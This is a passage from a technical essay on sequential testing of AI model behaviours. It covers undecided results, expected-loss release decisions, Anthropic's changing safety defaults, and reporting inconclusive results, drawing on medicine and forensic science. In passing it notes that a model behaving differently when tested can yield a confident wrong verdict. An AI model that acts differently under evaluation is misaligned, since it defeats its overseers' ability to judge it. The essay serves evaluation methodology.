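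For tests that identify an unknown model, Das and Gupta's calibration runs can reveal a similar gap. If no probe appears to separate some pair of candidates, the tester can conclude, with a known risk of error, that the existing probes cannot separate every pair by the required amount. The remedy is to build a new probe or to score the responses in more detail, since sorting them into a few categories can hide real differences.

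### When the true explanation is missing

A missing explanation can leave the log-odds moving back and forth, because some results favour one wrong explanation and some favour the other. In the earlier example of the failing agent, rewritten instructions led to success in 5% of runs if the agent lacked the skill and 80% if it had misread the task. If the real cause is a faulty tool and the agent succeeds in 36% of runs, the effects of successes and failures on the log-odds roughly cancel out on average. In other cases, a missing explanation can produce a quick and confident mistake.

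Two failures in a row are then enough to declare that the agent lacks the skill. About 91% of such tests would end within six runs, all with a wrong answer. The tester could discover the mistake by continuing. For example, seven successes in 20 runs would have a probability below 1 in 25,000 whether the true success rate was 5% or 80%. A tester should therefore check whether the results are plausible under the winning hypothesis, as well as whether they favour it over the others.

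Adding an "other" hypothesis can help, as in Liu and Wang's security study, but the tester has to guess what results that hypothesis predicts.

### Mixtures and changes

Suppose a model invents citations in 35% of answers about medicine and 5% of answers about law. If a tester draws prompts equally from both subjects, the overall rate is 20%, and most tests with 20 runs end undecided. Separate tests would correctly place medicine near the higher rate after about 13 runs and law near the lower rate after about 16.

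This works only if the tester knows which contexts matter. A gateway's customer, for example, cannot see which requests go to a substitute model. Halving the substitute's share of requests roughly doubles the number of queries needed if its strings are easy to recognise, and can quadruple it if they are not.

Requests may also go to the substitute in long blocks, such as whole sessions, so successive results are not independent. Zhang and colleagues simulated 80 queries with a 30% share for the substitute. Detection fell from 100% with independent queries to 77% with blocks averaging 16 queries. The 95% interval for the substitute's share contained the true share in only 35% of cases, down from 92%. Spreading the same number of queries over more sessions would reduce the problem.

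If the company replaces the model during a test, the early and late results may cancel out. For example, ten runs at a rate of 30% raise the log-odds by 1.5 on average, and ten more at 10% lower them by 1.2. Liu and Wang reset the probabilities to their starting values whenever the simulated incident changed. They kept the earlier observations on record but stopped counting them as current evidence. Their simulator signalled each change, but a company may replace a model without notice. A tester can look for a change by repeating some early prompts at the end.

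Results can differ after only a few days. When Li and colleagues repeated 2,783 decisions on a commercial model five days later, 96.3% were the same, though some of the differences may have been random.

### Scoring errors and biased evidence

Scoring errors can make a clear case look borderline. Suppose a scorer gives the wrong label to 10% of outputs, whether or not they contain an invented citation. A model with a true rate of 10% then appears to have a rate of 18%, close to the point where the log-odds stop drifting. With a cap of 20 runs, the share of undecided tests rises from 49% to 65%, and the share that wrongly end at 30% rises from 2% to 18%.

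If the tester knows the scorer's error rate, the test can compare the rates the scorer would report, 18% and 34%, instead of 10% and 30%. This restores the error guarantee but raises the forecast number of runs from 25 and 19 to about 46 and 40.

A tester can find such errors beforehand by running the scorer on outputs with known faults. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in a simulated workplace, does this with about seven deliberately wrong runs per task. Of its checks, 92.8% fail on at least one of those runs, and the remaining 7.2% fail on none.

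A scorer can also fail to reach a verdict. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes judge models that used up their text limit before deciding whether a mathematical solution was sound. Under the majority rule, a solution could then fail even though no judge had rejected it. To find the largest possible effect, the researchers recalculated the results with every missing verdict counted as an approval. *CoworkerBench* leaves a run unscored if its judge cannot decide one of the checks.

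Allowing an undecided result protects against conclusions drawn from too little evidence, but not from biased evidence. If a scorer misses two in three invented citations, a model with a 30% rate looks exactly like a correctly scored model with a 10% rate. With a cap of 20 runs, the test would wrongly conclude that the rate is 10% in 48% of cases, and a larger cap would make that mistake more likely. A model that behaves differently when tested can also produce a confident wrong verdict.

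## What should a system do when it receives an undecided diagnosis?

A person who reads "undecided" can ask for details, but a program can't unless its code provides for that. Suppose a company's release software stores the result of the citation test in a true-or-false field called "behaviour found", which is true only if the test result is the 30% rate. If the software releases every model whose field is false, it will release a model with an undecided result and report "no problem found", just as if the test had cleared it.

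If the programmer had called the field "behaviour ruled out" and had the software release only models marked true, the software would have held the model back after the same undecided test. The release decision would have depended on the name of a field, without anyone having considered the safety question. Leaving the field empty does not solve this, because many programming languages treat an empty value as false.

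"Undecided" therefore needs its own value, and the software should stop with an error if nobody has specified how to handle that value. The record should also include the posterior, which shows how risky each possible action is, and the reason for stopping, which shows which remedy could work.

### Choosing the action with the smallest expected loss

Suppose that releasing a model with the 30% rate costs 10 units and holding back a model with the 10% rate costs 1. A human review, which for now always finds the true rate, costs 0.5. If p is the posterior probability of the 30% rate, the expected losses are:

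release: 10 × p; hold back: 1 − p; review: 0.5

The test that ended with three hits in 20 runs gave the higher rate a posterior probability of 0.27. The expected loss is 2.7 for releasing that model, 0.73 for holding it back and 0.5 for reviewing it. The company should therefore review it, even though the lower rate is almost three times as likely as the higher one.

If no reviewer is available, the company should hold the model back if the posterior is above 1/11, the limit found earlier for losses in this ratio. If a reviewer is available, the company should release the model if the posterior is below 0.05, hold it back if the posterior is above 0.5, and send it for review if the posterior is in between.

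The losses are guesses, but the decision is not very sensitive to them. At a posterior of 0.27, holding back is better than releasing as long as the loss from a wrong release is at least 2.7 times the loss from a wrong delay.

A 20-run test can end undecided with two, three, four or five hits, and the best action differs:

| Hits | Posterior for 30% | Loss if released | Loss if held back | Loss if reviewed | Best action |
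|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.50 | Review |
| 3 | 0.27 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.50 | Review |
| 4 | 0.59 | 5.9 | 0.41 | 0.50 | Hold back |
| 5 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 0.15 | 0.50 | Hold back |

Of the 420 or so undecided results in the earlier example of 1,000 tests, 173 come from models with the 30% rate. The total expected loss on the 420 depends heavily on what the software does with them:

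| Treatment of undecided results | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Release all | 1,729 |
| Hold all back | 247 |
| Review all | 210 |
| Choose the best action for each posterior | 173 |

The true-or-false field produces the first row. Most of the improvement comes from no longer treating "undecided" as a pass. Forwarding the posterior saves a further 37 units compared with reviewing everything.

### Is another probe worth its price?

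More probes are worth running only if their results could change the action. Their value is the smallest expected loss from acting now, minus the average of the smallest expected loss from acting after the results. *Are We Testing Too Much?* uses the same reasoning when it describes the main advantage of sequential evaluation as directing effort to where it can still change the result.

Suppose the posterior is 0.27 and no reviewer is available. Another hit would raise the posterior to 0.53, and a clean run would lower it to 0.23. The company would hold the model back in either case, so a single run has no value for the decision. Expected information gain would still give the run a positive value, because it measures the expected fall in uncertainty even when the result can't change what the company does.

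Several runs together can still be valuable. If a reviewer is available, 20 more runs would lower the expected loss from 0.50 to 0.26 and leave only about a quarter of such cases for review. The batch is worth running if it adds no more than 0.24 units of loss in total, or 0.012 per run. But one run alone would lower the expected loss by less than 0.005, so if each run added 0.01, a program that considered runs one at a time would stop, even though the batch of 20 would be worthwhile. The program should also calculate the value of larger batches.

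### Keeping several repairs open

Hwang and Won (2026), in *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, tested a controller that acts before it has settled on one explanation. They simulated 24 devices, each with two stages that worked only with certain combinations of four on-off settings. The controller started with a wrong rule for each stage, and six observations left several corrected rules possible. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed one correction per stage and got 16 of the 48 exactly right. On each task, the controller could try a route through the device, buy a test, or use a backup that always worked but cost 8 units.

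A controller that treated the proposed corrections as certain used 9,227 units on 1,536 tasks. A second controller gave each proposal half the probability and divided the rest evenly among all the corrections that fitted the observations. It used 9,030 units, 2.1% less, without running any tests. When it could also run tests at 0.25 units each, and did so only if the expected saving exceeded that amount, its total fell by a further 7.8%. At 1 unit per test, testing saved almost nothing, and at 4 units the controller ran no tests.

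In one task, the controller estimated a 28% chance that a certain combination would work in the second stage. If it did, the best route would use 3.41 units on average. If it did not, the controller would still need the backup, which used 8. The test was therefore expected to save 0.28 × (8 − 3.41), or about 1.3 units, and running it used 1. The controller ran the test, the combination worked, and the task used 4.25 units in total instead of 8. A controller that gave every possible correction equal probability did better still, choosing a successful route without a test and using 3.25 units.

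The approach also did worse in other comparisons. Treating the proposals as certain used fewer resources on 9 of the 24 devices, while keeping the alternatives used fewer on 8. When resetting and preparing the device were counted as part of each test, testing no longer saved anything on separate tasks. The controller that favoured the proposals ran no tests, and the one with equal probabilities ran some and used slightly more resources than it would have without them.

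Hwang and Won also ran 64 jobs in a row on each device and let every controller learn from its ordinary work. Allowing up to four tests per device lowered the total cost of the controller that favoured the proposals by 5.1%, although its costs rose on 13 of the 24 devices. A controller that started with equal probabilities and ran no tests had a total cost 1.4% lower than that controller with tests, though the difference could be due to chance. Adding tests to the equal-probability controller raised its costs slightly.

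A likely reason is that the controller with equal probabilities used the backup less. It went straight to the backup on 571 jobs, compared with 741 for the untested controller that favoured the proposals, so it saw more of its own successes and failures. It disproved 30 of the 32 wrong proposals, while the other controller disproved 16. Caution can therefore prolong uncertainty, because a company that holds a model back learns nothing from its use. These devices had no randomness, so one observation could permanently rule out a correction. A hit from a language model only shifts the odds, so each test would usually settle less.

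### Passing the case to a stronger judge

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a chain of language models that predicts which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. A small, cheap model judges first, and if its confidence is too low, the case goes to a larger one. If the confidence of the last model, GPT-4, is also too low, the system abstains.

Language models tend to overstate their confidence, so the researchers measured it indirectly. They gave each judge the same pair of answers up to five times, each time with examples of a different person's choices, and averaged the results, so that confidence is low when these simulated people disagree. This method halved the calibration error of GPT-4's confidence.

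Jung and colleagues set the thresholds using several hundred pairs that people had already judged. They lowered each threshold as far as they could while keeping an upper confidence limit on the rate of disagreement with people within the target. The resulting guarantee applies only to the judgements the system gives, whereas the bound for BARS limits errors as a share of all questions.

With a target of 85% agreement with people on real chatbot conversations, the chain judged 63% of the pairs. It met the target in 91% of 1,000 repetitions, each with a different random choice of calibration pairs. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the judgements. When GPT-4 judged every pair, it agreed with people about 78% of the time. The models are old, but the method does not depend on which ones the tester uses.

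Escalating through the chain with five simulated people cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one simulated person, it cost a third less than GPT-4 and still judged 61% of the pairs.

The pairs on which the system abstained were also harder for people. On average, 82% of annotators agreed with the majority on those pairs, compared with 90% on the pairs the system judged. So a human reviewer may also get a difficult case wrong. Suppose the reviewer in the loss calculation errs with probability e, whichever rate is true. At a posterior of 0.27, the expected loss of review rises to 0.5 + 3.43 × e, and holding the model back is better once e exceeds about 7%.

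A reviewer can look up whether a citation exists, while preferences between chatbot answers are partly a matter of taste. But rereading the same 20 outputs can only correct the scoring. If the test ended undecided because its cap was too small, the reviewer needs new evidence about the rate of the behaviour, such as more runs or information about how the company trained the model.

### Accept, reject or defer

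The system in *TrustAgent-RFF* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies radio transmitters by small flaws in their hardware. Its classifier can be confident and wrong when the receiver or the surroundings have changed, so the system has four additional checks, such as whether the answer stays the same when the signal is slightly altered. The checks use 1, 1, 2 and 4 units of a limited budget, and a small language model chooses which to run next. A fixed formula turns the results into a trust score, and the system accepts the identification if the score is high enough and rejects it if the score is low enough. If the score is still in between when the language model stops or no remaining check fits the budget, the system defers.

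The language model controls only the order and number of checks, much like the arrangement recommended earlier for automated auditors. It used an average of 2.2 checks at a cost of 3.7 units, compared with 8 units for running all four.

When the classifier was at least 90% confident, 39.6% of its identifications were wrong. The system accepted 59.5% of these confident identifications, and 32.4% of the accepted ones were wrong. The benefit varied greatly between datasets. On one set of Wi-Fi signals, the error rate fell from 45% to 22%, but the system accepted only 28% of the identifications. On another set, recorded at new distances, it accepted half, and the error rate fell only from 84% to 83%. The researchers had set the thresholds using signals from the original conditions, so the trust score could fail under new conditions along with the classifier.

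These figures cover only the identifications the system accepted, so they do not show whether deferring was better than rejecting. Deferring also does not determine the final action, since a door lock that receives this answer must still either open or stay shut.

### Steps that can be undone

A company that cannot get more evidence in time can look for an action that does limited damage if it is wrong. For example, it could release the model to a few customers and monitor the outputs. Suppose the loss is 2 units if the model has the 30% rate, because the company catches the problem early, and 0.2 if it has the 10% rate. At a posterior of 0.27, the expected loss is 0.69, slightly lower than for holding the model back but higher than for review. At 0.09, it is 0.36, lower than for any of the other three actions.

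In May 2025, Anthropic applied safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) to its model Claude Opus 4, although its announcement said it had not yet determined whether the model required them. The safeguards include software that blocks dangerous answers and stronger protection against theft of the model. They were required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's decision was reversible and did not involve a formal sequential test.

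Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before establishing that they were needed. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, so Anthropic could not rule out the need. It also wanted to have the safeguards working before they became necessary, and to start improving them early. They required extra computing and would block some legitimate requests by mistake. Anthropic continued its evaluation and said it might return to the weaker safeguards if they proved sufficient.

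Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) also set a default. It required the company to show that a model was far enough below the danger threshold. If the company could not, it promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". An advantage is that the company chooses the rule before it knows which model the rule will delay.

Anthropic later took this idea further for a threshold on automating AI research. In February 2026, it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed this threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had therefore promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly more capable model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. If a precaution is easy enough to take, a company can take it in every case and does not need a decisive test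 result.

### What became of that default

Anthropic (2026), explaining a complete rewrite of its policy, reports that the ASL-3 safeguards proved affordable but the thresholds were much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not establish that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Anthropic protected its own models by acting as if the threshold had been crossed, but the uncertainty weakened its case for persuading other companies and governments to act.

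Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the ASL-3 protections but replaces the old default. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations if other companies do not. The policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version in December.

Some of its thresholds allow for uncertainty in another way. The one for automated AI research can be met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the announcement rested on expectations about future models, and that Anthropic had written in a document dated the day before that it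 did not consider its newest model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are compatible because the document concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research.

### The price of caution

In the example, a company that held back all 420 undecided models would delay the 247 that have the lower rate, but the loss from that delay is far smaller than the loss from releasing the other 173. This comparison already accounts for the objection that cautious defaults mostly delay harmless models.

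The objection is stronger when the behaviour is rare. With the earlier prior of one model in ten, the 30% rate has a posterior probability of only 0.04 after three hits in 20 runs. Releasing the model then has an expected loss of 0.4, which is lower than for review or holding back. A company should base its default on a posterior calculated from a realistic prior rather than on the word "undecided" alone.

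A company may also abandon a default that is too burdensome, so a more modest precaution that it will keep may be safer. Anthropic warned that the safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and it rewrote its policy before it reached those levels.

### Too many cases for the reviewers

Reviewers may also be unable to keep up. The rule above would send them about 236 of every 1,000 models tested, all with two or three hits. Jung and colleagues introduce their system with the example of a million pairs of answers. If the system judged 63% of them, people would have to judge the other 370,000 or leave them unjudged.

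If the reviewers can handle only 100 cases, they should take those in which review saves the most, which are the models with two hits rather than the more suspicious ones with three. With two hits, releasing the model and holding it back are almost equally bad, and review saves 0.39 units compared with the better option. With three hits, review saves only 0.23 units, so the company can hold those models back until a reviewer is free.

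Raising the cap from 20 runs to 40 would also shorten the queue, by cutting the number of undecided results from about 420 to 105. If the reviewers are overloaded, adding runs is probably the better choice.

### Who gains from an undecided result?

The default also affects how much testing a company is willing to pay for. If undecided models go on sale, a company whose model has the 30% rate has reason to keep the test short, because the two-run test described earlier makes release certain, while a cap of 20 runs lowers the chance of release to 37%. If undecided models stay off the market, a company whose model has a 10% rate has reason to pay for a longer test, because its chance of release rises from 48% with 20 runs to more than 80% with 40.

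The second default creates the opposite temptation for anyone who wants to block a model. A test capped at 11 runs can never clear a model, because clearing one takes at least 12 runs, even if all of them are clean. Whoever gains from an undecided result should therefore not set the cap alone. A regulator could require that a test have, say, an 80% chance of reaching a decision under either rate before its result counts. A cap of 40 runs would meet that standard.

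A company can also get around a cautious default by repeating the test. A 20-run test wrongly clears a model with the 30% rate about 2.2% of the time. If the company started afresh after each failure, it would have about an even chance of at least one wrong clearance in 30 tests. It should instead continue from the odds it had already reached.

When a decision depends on argument, as in Anthropic's current policy, the company can also influence the result by choosing what counts as enough evidence. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises to make a good argument but decides for itself what a good argument is.

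Outside reviewers are a partial answer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low. But it thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. METR published this view five days before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

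However, the current policy requires such a review only if Anthropic both concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and removes important information from the public report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request a review in other cases. Unless it does, the policy doesn't require one when Anthropic can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

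## How should undecided results be counted in a summary?

Suppose a company tests a model for 200 behaviours, using a separate sequential test for each. The tester declares 30 behaviours present and 120 absent, and the other 50 tests end undecided. The share of behaviours present then depends on how the company counts those 50:

| Treatment of the 50 undecided behaviours | Calculation | Share present |
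|---|---|---|
| Left out | 30/150 | 20% |
| Counted as absent | 30/200 | 15% |
| Counted as present | 80/200 | 40% |

If every declaration is right, the true share is between 15% and 40%, whatever the undecided tests would have shown with more probes. With a posterior threshold of 0.95, about 7 or 8 of the 150 declarations could be wrong. If 8 were wrong, all in the same direction, the true share could be as low as 11% or as high as 44%.

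The 20% figure is correct only if exactly 10 of the 50 undecided behaviours are present. That would be the same proportion as among the decided ones, and there is usually no reason to expect the two proportions to match.

### Why leaving them out misleads

Many of the undecided behaviours have rates close to the limit, so they are not a random sample of the 200. In the citation test with a cap of 20 runs, the tester always reaches a decision on a behaviour that appears in every run or in none, but 63% of tests end undecided when the rate is 20%.

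The test may also reach one answer more easily than the other. In the earlier example of 1,000 citation tests, half the models had the 30% rate and half had the 10% rate. The tester reached a decision on 327 models with the 30% rate but only 253 with the 10% rate. A summary that left out the undecided tests would put the share with the higher rate at 56% instead of 50%.

Weak probes cause a similar distortion. Suppose the company tested 160 of its behaviours with single prompts and 40 with long agent tasks, which were so expensive that it could afford only a few runs of each:

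| Type of test | Present | Absent | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | 18 | 117 | 25 |
| Agent tasks | 12 | 3 | 25 |

Among the decided behaviours, 13% of those tested with single prompts are present, compared with 80% of those tested with agent tasks. If the undecided behaviours in each group resemble the decided ones, about 27% of all 200 are present. The overall figure of 20% is too low because agent tasks make up a fifth of the tests but only a tenth of the decisions.

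A company that wants a single estimate can add up the posteriors, though the accuracy of the estimate depends on the prior. If the 50 undecided behaviours have an average posterior of 0.4, about 20 of them are probably present, which brings the total to 50, or 25%.

### Coverage and the error rate among decisions

Two figures describe how well a test performs when it can end undecided:

coverage = decided tests ÷ all tests

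error rate among decisions = wrong decisions ÷ decided tests

The company's coverage is 150/200, or 75%. To measure its error rate, it would have to run the test on models whose behaviour it already knows.

A tester can lower the error rate simply by deciding fewer cases. The following figures are for 1,000 citation tests with a cap of 20 runs, half of them on models with each rate:

| Posterior threshold | Coverage | Wrong decisions | Error rate among decisions |
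|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, with forced choices at the cap | 100% | 121 | 12% |
| 0.90 | 79% | 64 | 8% |
| 0.95 | 58% | 23 | 4% |
| 0.99 | 24% | 2 | 0.7% |

The probes are equally informative in every row. A company that advertised an error rate of 0.7% would have achieved it by giving no answer for three quarters of the models. Landsheer (2018), in *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results*, describes the same trade-off in medicine, where two methods that give doctors high certainty can leave large groups of patients without a result.

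A tester can compare two tests fairly by adjusting their thresholds until both decide the same share of cases, then comparing their error rates. Alternatively, the tester can assign a penalty to each outcome. If the penalty is 10 for a wrong decision and 1 for an undecided test, the threshold of 0.95 has the lowest total in the table, at about 650, compared with about 770 at 0.99, 850 at 0.90 and 1,210 with forced choices. If the penalty for a wrong decision is only 3, forced choice has the lowest total. The penalties are a matter of judgement, but stating them lets readers substitute their own.

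### Inconclusive results in medicine

Medical researchers have written guidance on this problem, but many studies do not follow it. In 2013, *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, by Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, collected 22 reviews that had checked a total of 1,156 studies against a reporting standard. Only 35% of the studies had reported inconclusive results adequately.

Their main example is a type of CT scan for bladder cancer:

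| Scan result | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 |
| Negative | 8 | 497 |

The usual measures are sensitivity, the share of patients with cancer whose scan is positive, and specificity, the share of patients without cancer whose scan is negative. Both depend on what happens to the 111 inconclusive scans:

| Treatment of inconclusive scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
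|---|---|---|
| Left out | 94% | 99.8% |
| Counted as positive | 95% | 83% |
| Counted as negative | 88% | 99.8% |
| Counted as wrong | 88% | 83% |
| Counted as right | 95% | 99.8% |

Leaving out inconclusive scans makes the scan look almost as good as counting every one as correct. Shinkins and colleagues recommend counting them according to what doctors would do next. Patients with an inconclusive scan would still need a bladder examination, just like those with a positive one, so inconclusive scans should count as positive. The share of positive patients who have cancer then falls from 99% to 58%, which gives a more realistic idea of how many people would be examined unnecessarily. By the same reasoning, a company that holds back undecided models should include them when it reports how many harmless models its test delays.

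Researchers can also leave out the inconclusive scans and report the coverage, which medical researchers call the test yield. Coverage here is 85%. Of all scans, 84% gave the right answer, compared with 99% of the conclusive ones. But Shinkins and colleagues warn that readers may ignore these less familiar figures and remember only the sensitivity and specificity.

A stricter approach is to count every inconclusive result as wrong. EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*, part of a widely used reporting guideline, calls this the worst-case scenario and cites an appendicitis study that used it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends the same approach, calling it "intention to diagnose", because excluding ambiguous patients can leave a study with only the extreme cases.

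An inconclusive result can still be informative. About 20% of the patients in the CT study had cancer, but only 9% of those with an inconclusive scan did. An inconclusive scan therefore made cancer less likely, but not unlikely enough to safely send the patient home.

Shinkins and colleagues separate these results from failed tests, such as those on a contaminated urine sample. A laboratory can often repeat a failed test, but repeating a borderline one would probably give another borderline result. They recommend reporting failures separately, with their causes. In a test of a language model, a judge that stops before giving a verdict is a failure, while a test that reaches its cap produces a valid but undecided result.

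Failures may not be random either. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2022) reports evidence from studies of forensic examiners that those who made the most errors also left unusually many comparisons unanswered. Similarly, an AI agent's runs may be more likely to time out when the agent is behaving badly.

### The dispute in forensic science

Firearms examiners compare the marks on a bullet from a crime scene with those on bullets from a suspect's gun. They report an "identification" if they conclude that the gun fired the crime-scene bullet, an "elimination" if they conclude that it didn't, and "inconclusive" if they can't conclude either. American judges often consider a method's error rate when deciding whether to admit expert testimony, so how researchers count inconclusive answers can affect a trial.

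In an FBI study, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, tested 173 volunteers. They made 2,842 comparisons of bullets from different guns, which led to 20 false identifications, 961 correct eliminations and 1,861 inconclusive answers. The false-positive rate could be any of the following:

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | False-positive rate |
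|---|---|---|
| Included in the total but not as errors | 20/2,842 | 0.7% |
| Left out | 20/981 | 2.0% |
| Those closest to an identification counted as errors | 288/2,842 | 10.1% |
| All counted as errors | 1,881/2,842 | 66% |

Monson and colleagues used the lowest figure. The argument for it is that "inconclusive" is the proper answer when the marks are too poor to support a conclusion, and an examiner should not have to guess.

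Maryland's Supreme Court was not persuaded by this argument in Abruquah v. State (2023). In one study where every bullet had a match, examiners gave only 8 inconclusive answers out of 10,445. In the FBI study, where many bullets had no match, examiners called more than 65% of those bullets inconclusive. The court concluded that the choice to answer "inconclusive" seemed to depend on more than the marks on the bullets. It also noted that participants knew an inconclusive answer would not count against them.

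According to Khan and Carriquiry, a company that tests examiners' proficiency counted inconclusive answers as errors until about 1998, and seems to have stopped partly because of high error rates in firearms work.

Some critics would leave inconclusive answers out. A study of handwriting examiners reported 114 false positives in 3,713 comparisons, or 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that including inconclusive answers in the total effectively treated them as correct, and that the rate without them was 114/3,166, or 3.6%. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they had not treated inconclusive answers as correct, since including them also lowered the examiners' rates of correct decisions.

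The objection to leaving out undecided results is that forensic examiners choose which comparisons to decide. In *A call for open science in forensics*, Albright and Scurich (2024) call the resulting low error rates circular, because the rates show only that examiners do well on the cases they find easier.

Others would count some inconclusive answers as errors. Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, argue that "inconclusive" can be a wrong decision, for example if the marks were good enough for a conclusion. If inconclusive answers never counted as errors, an examiner could avoid errors by declining to decide. *The Neglected Error* (2024) points out that answering "inconclusive" instead of "elimination" can artificially lower the rate of false eliminations.

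It is hard to decide which inconclusive answers are wrong. One proposal is to ask a panel of experts whether the marks were sufficient. But Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, point out that a panel that found the marks insufficient would have to count an examiner's identification as wrong even if the same gun had fired both bullets. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a proficiency test in which almost half the answers were inconclusive. In its report on the test, the professional association said that some inconclusive answers might be inappropriate but gave no criteria for identifying them.

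Guyll and colleagues count inconclusive answers as neither right nor wrong, because such answers make no claim about which gun was used. In their study of 228 examiners, error rates were below 1% however they treated these answers. But the share of different-gun comparisons that examiners correctly eliminated was 99.1% when inconclusive answers were left out of the total and 63.5% when they were included. Examiners gave an inconclusive answer in 35.9% of different-gun comparisons and 6.5% of same-gun ones, so an inconclusive answer was itself evidence that the guns were different and could help a defendant.

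Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, support this view by comparing two imaginary methods. One always returns "inconclusive" and the other always gives the right answer, yet both have error rates of zero. The authors therefore recommend publishing a table of how often each of the three answers occurs for matching and for non-matching pairs. Readers can calculate any of the disputed error rates from that table, but they cannot reconstruct the table from an error rate.

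This seems the best solution, because it does not require anyone to decide what an inconclusive answer "really" is. It also allows for Dror and Scurich's concern, which Swofford and colleagues treat as a separate question of whether the examiner followed the method's procedures. That question is easier to answer for a sequential test of a model than for a firearms examination, because the tester sets a numerical threshold and a cap beforehand, while firearms examiners have no such threshold. An undecided result is appropriate if the test reached its cap without reaching the threshold, and a program can check this from the records.

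### How work on language models reports it

In machine learning, selective prediction is the study of models that can decline to answer. Researchers typically report coverage, the share of questions answered, together with the error rate on those questions, called selective risk. Liu and colleagues describe one family of methods that trades coverage against risk by adjusting a threshold or the model's training, and another that provides statistical guarantees about the risk. Jung and colleagues, for example, reported both their target for agreement with people and their system's coverage, which was 63% of pairs.

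A summary should also specify whether its error rate is a share of the answered questions or of all questions. On the MATH questions, BARS got 17.5% of the answered questions wrong, which was 8.75% of all questions. BARS answered only 40 of the 80 questions, so comparing its accuracy on those with a vote's accuracy on all 80 would be unfair. It would be fairer to score the vote only on the 40 questions where its majority was strongest.

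A single success rate avoids the problem of unequal coverage but encourages guessing. In their study of security alerts, Liu and Wang counted unresolved investigations as failures. Under this scoring, a wrong verdict counts the same as no verdict, so guessing can raise an investigator's score but can't lower it.

Low coverage may also be unavoidable. If a model answers 20% of questions wrongly and the target is 5%, even a system that could recognise every wrong answer would have to decline about 16% of the questions. A real system would have to decline more, since it would also reject some correct answers.

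A summary should also count the samples used on undecided cases, since leaving them out would understate how much sampling the test took. The 22% saving that Liu and colleagues report for BARS takes account of the samples it used on questions it then refused.

### The smallest useful table

A summary should give at least the number of behaviours declared present, declared absent and left undecided. Readers can calculate the coverage and the bounds from these counts, but not from a single figure such as "20% present". They also need an error rate for the declarations, either measured on models with known behaviour or, as here, implied by the posterior threshold. The summary should list failed tests, such as those where the scorer returned no verdict, on a separate line.

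| Result | Behaviours | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared present | 30 | 15% |
| Declared absent | 120 | 60% |
| Undecided | 50 | 25% |
| Declarations expected to be wrong (at most 5% of 150) | up to 7.5 | up to 3.75% |
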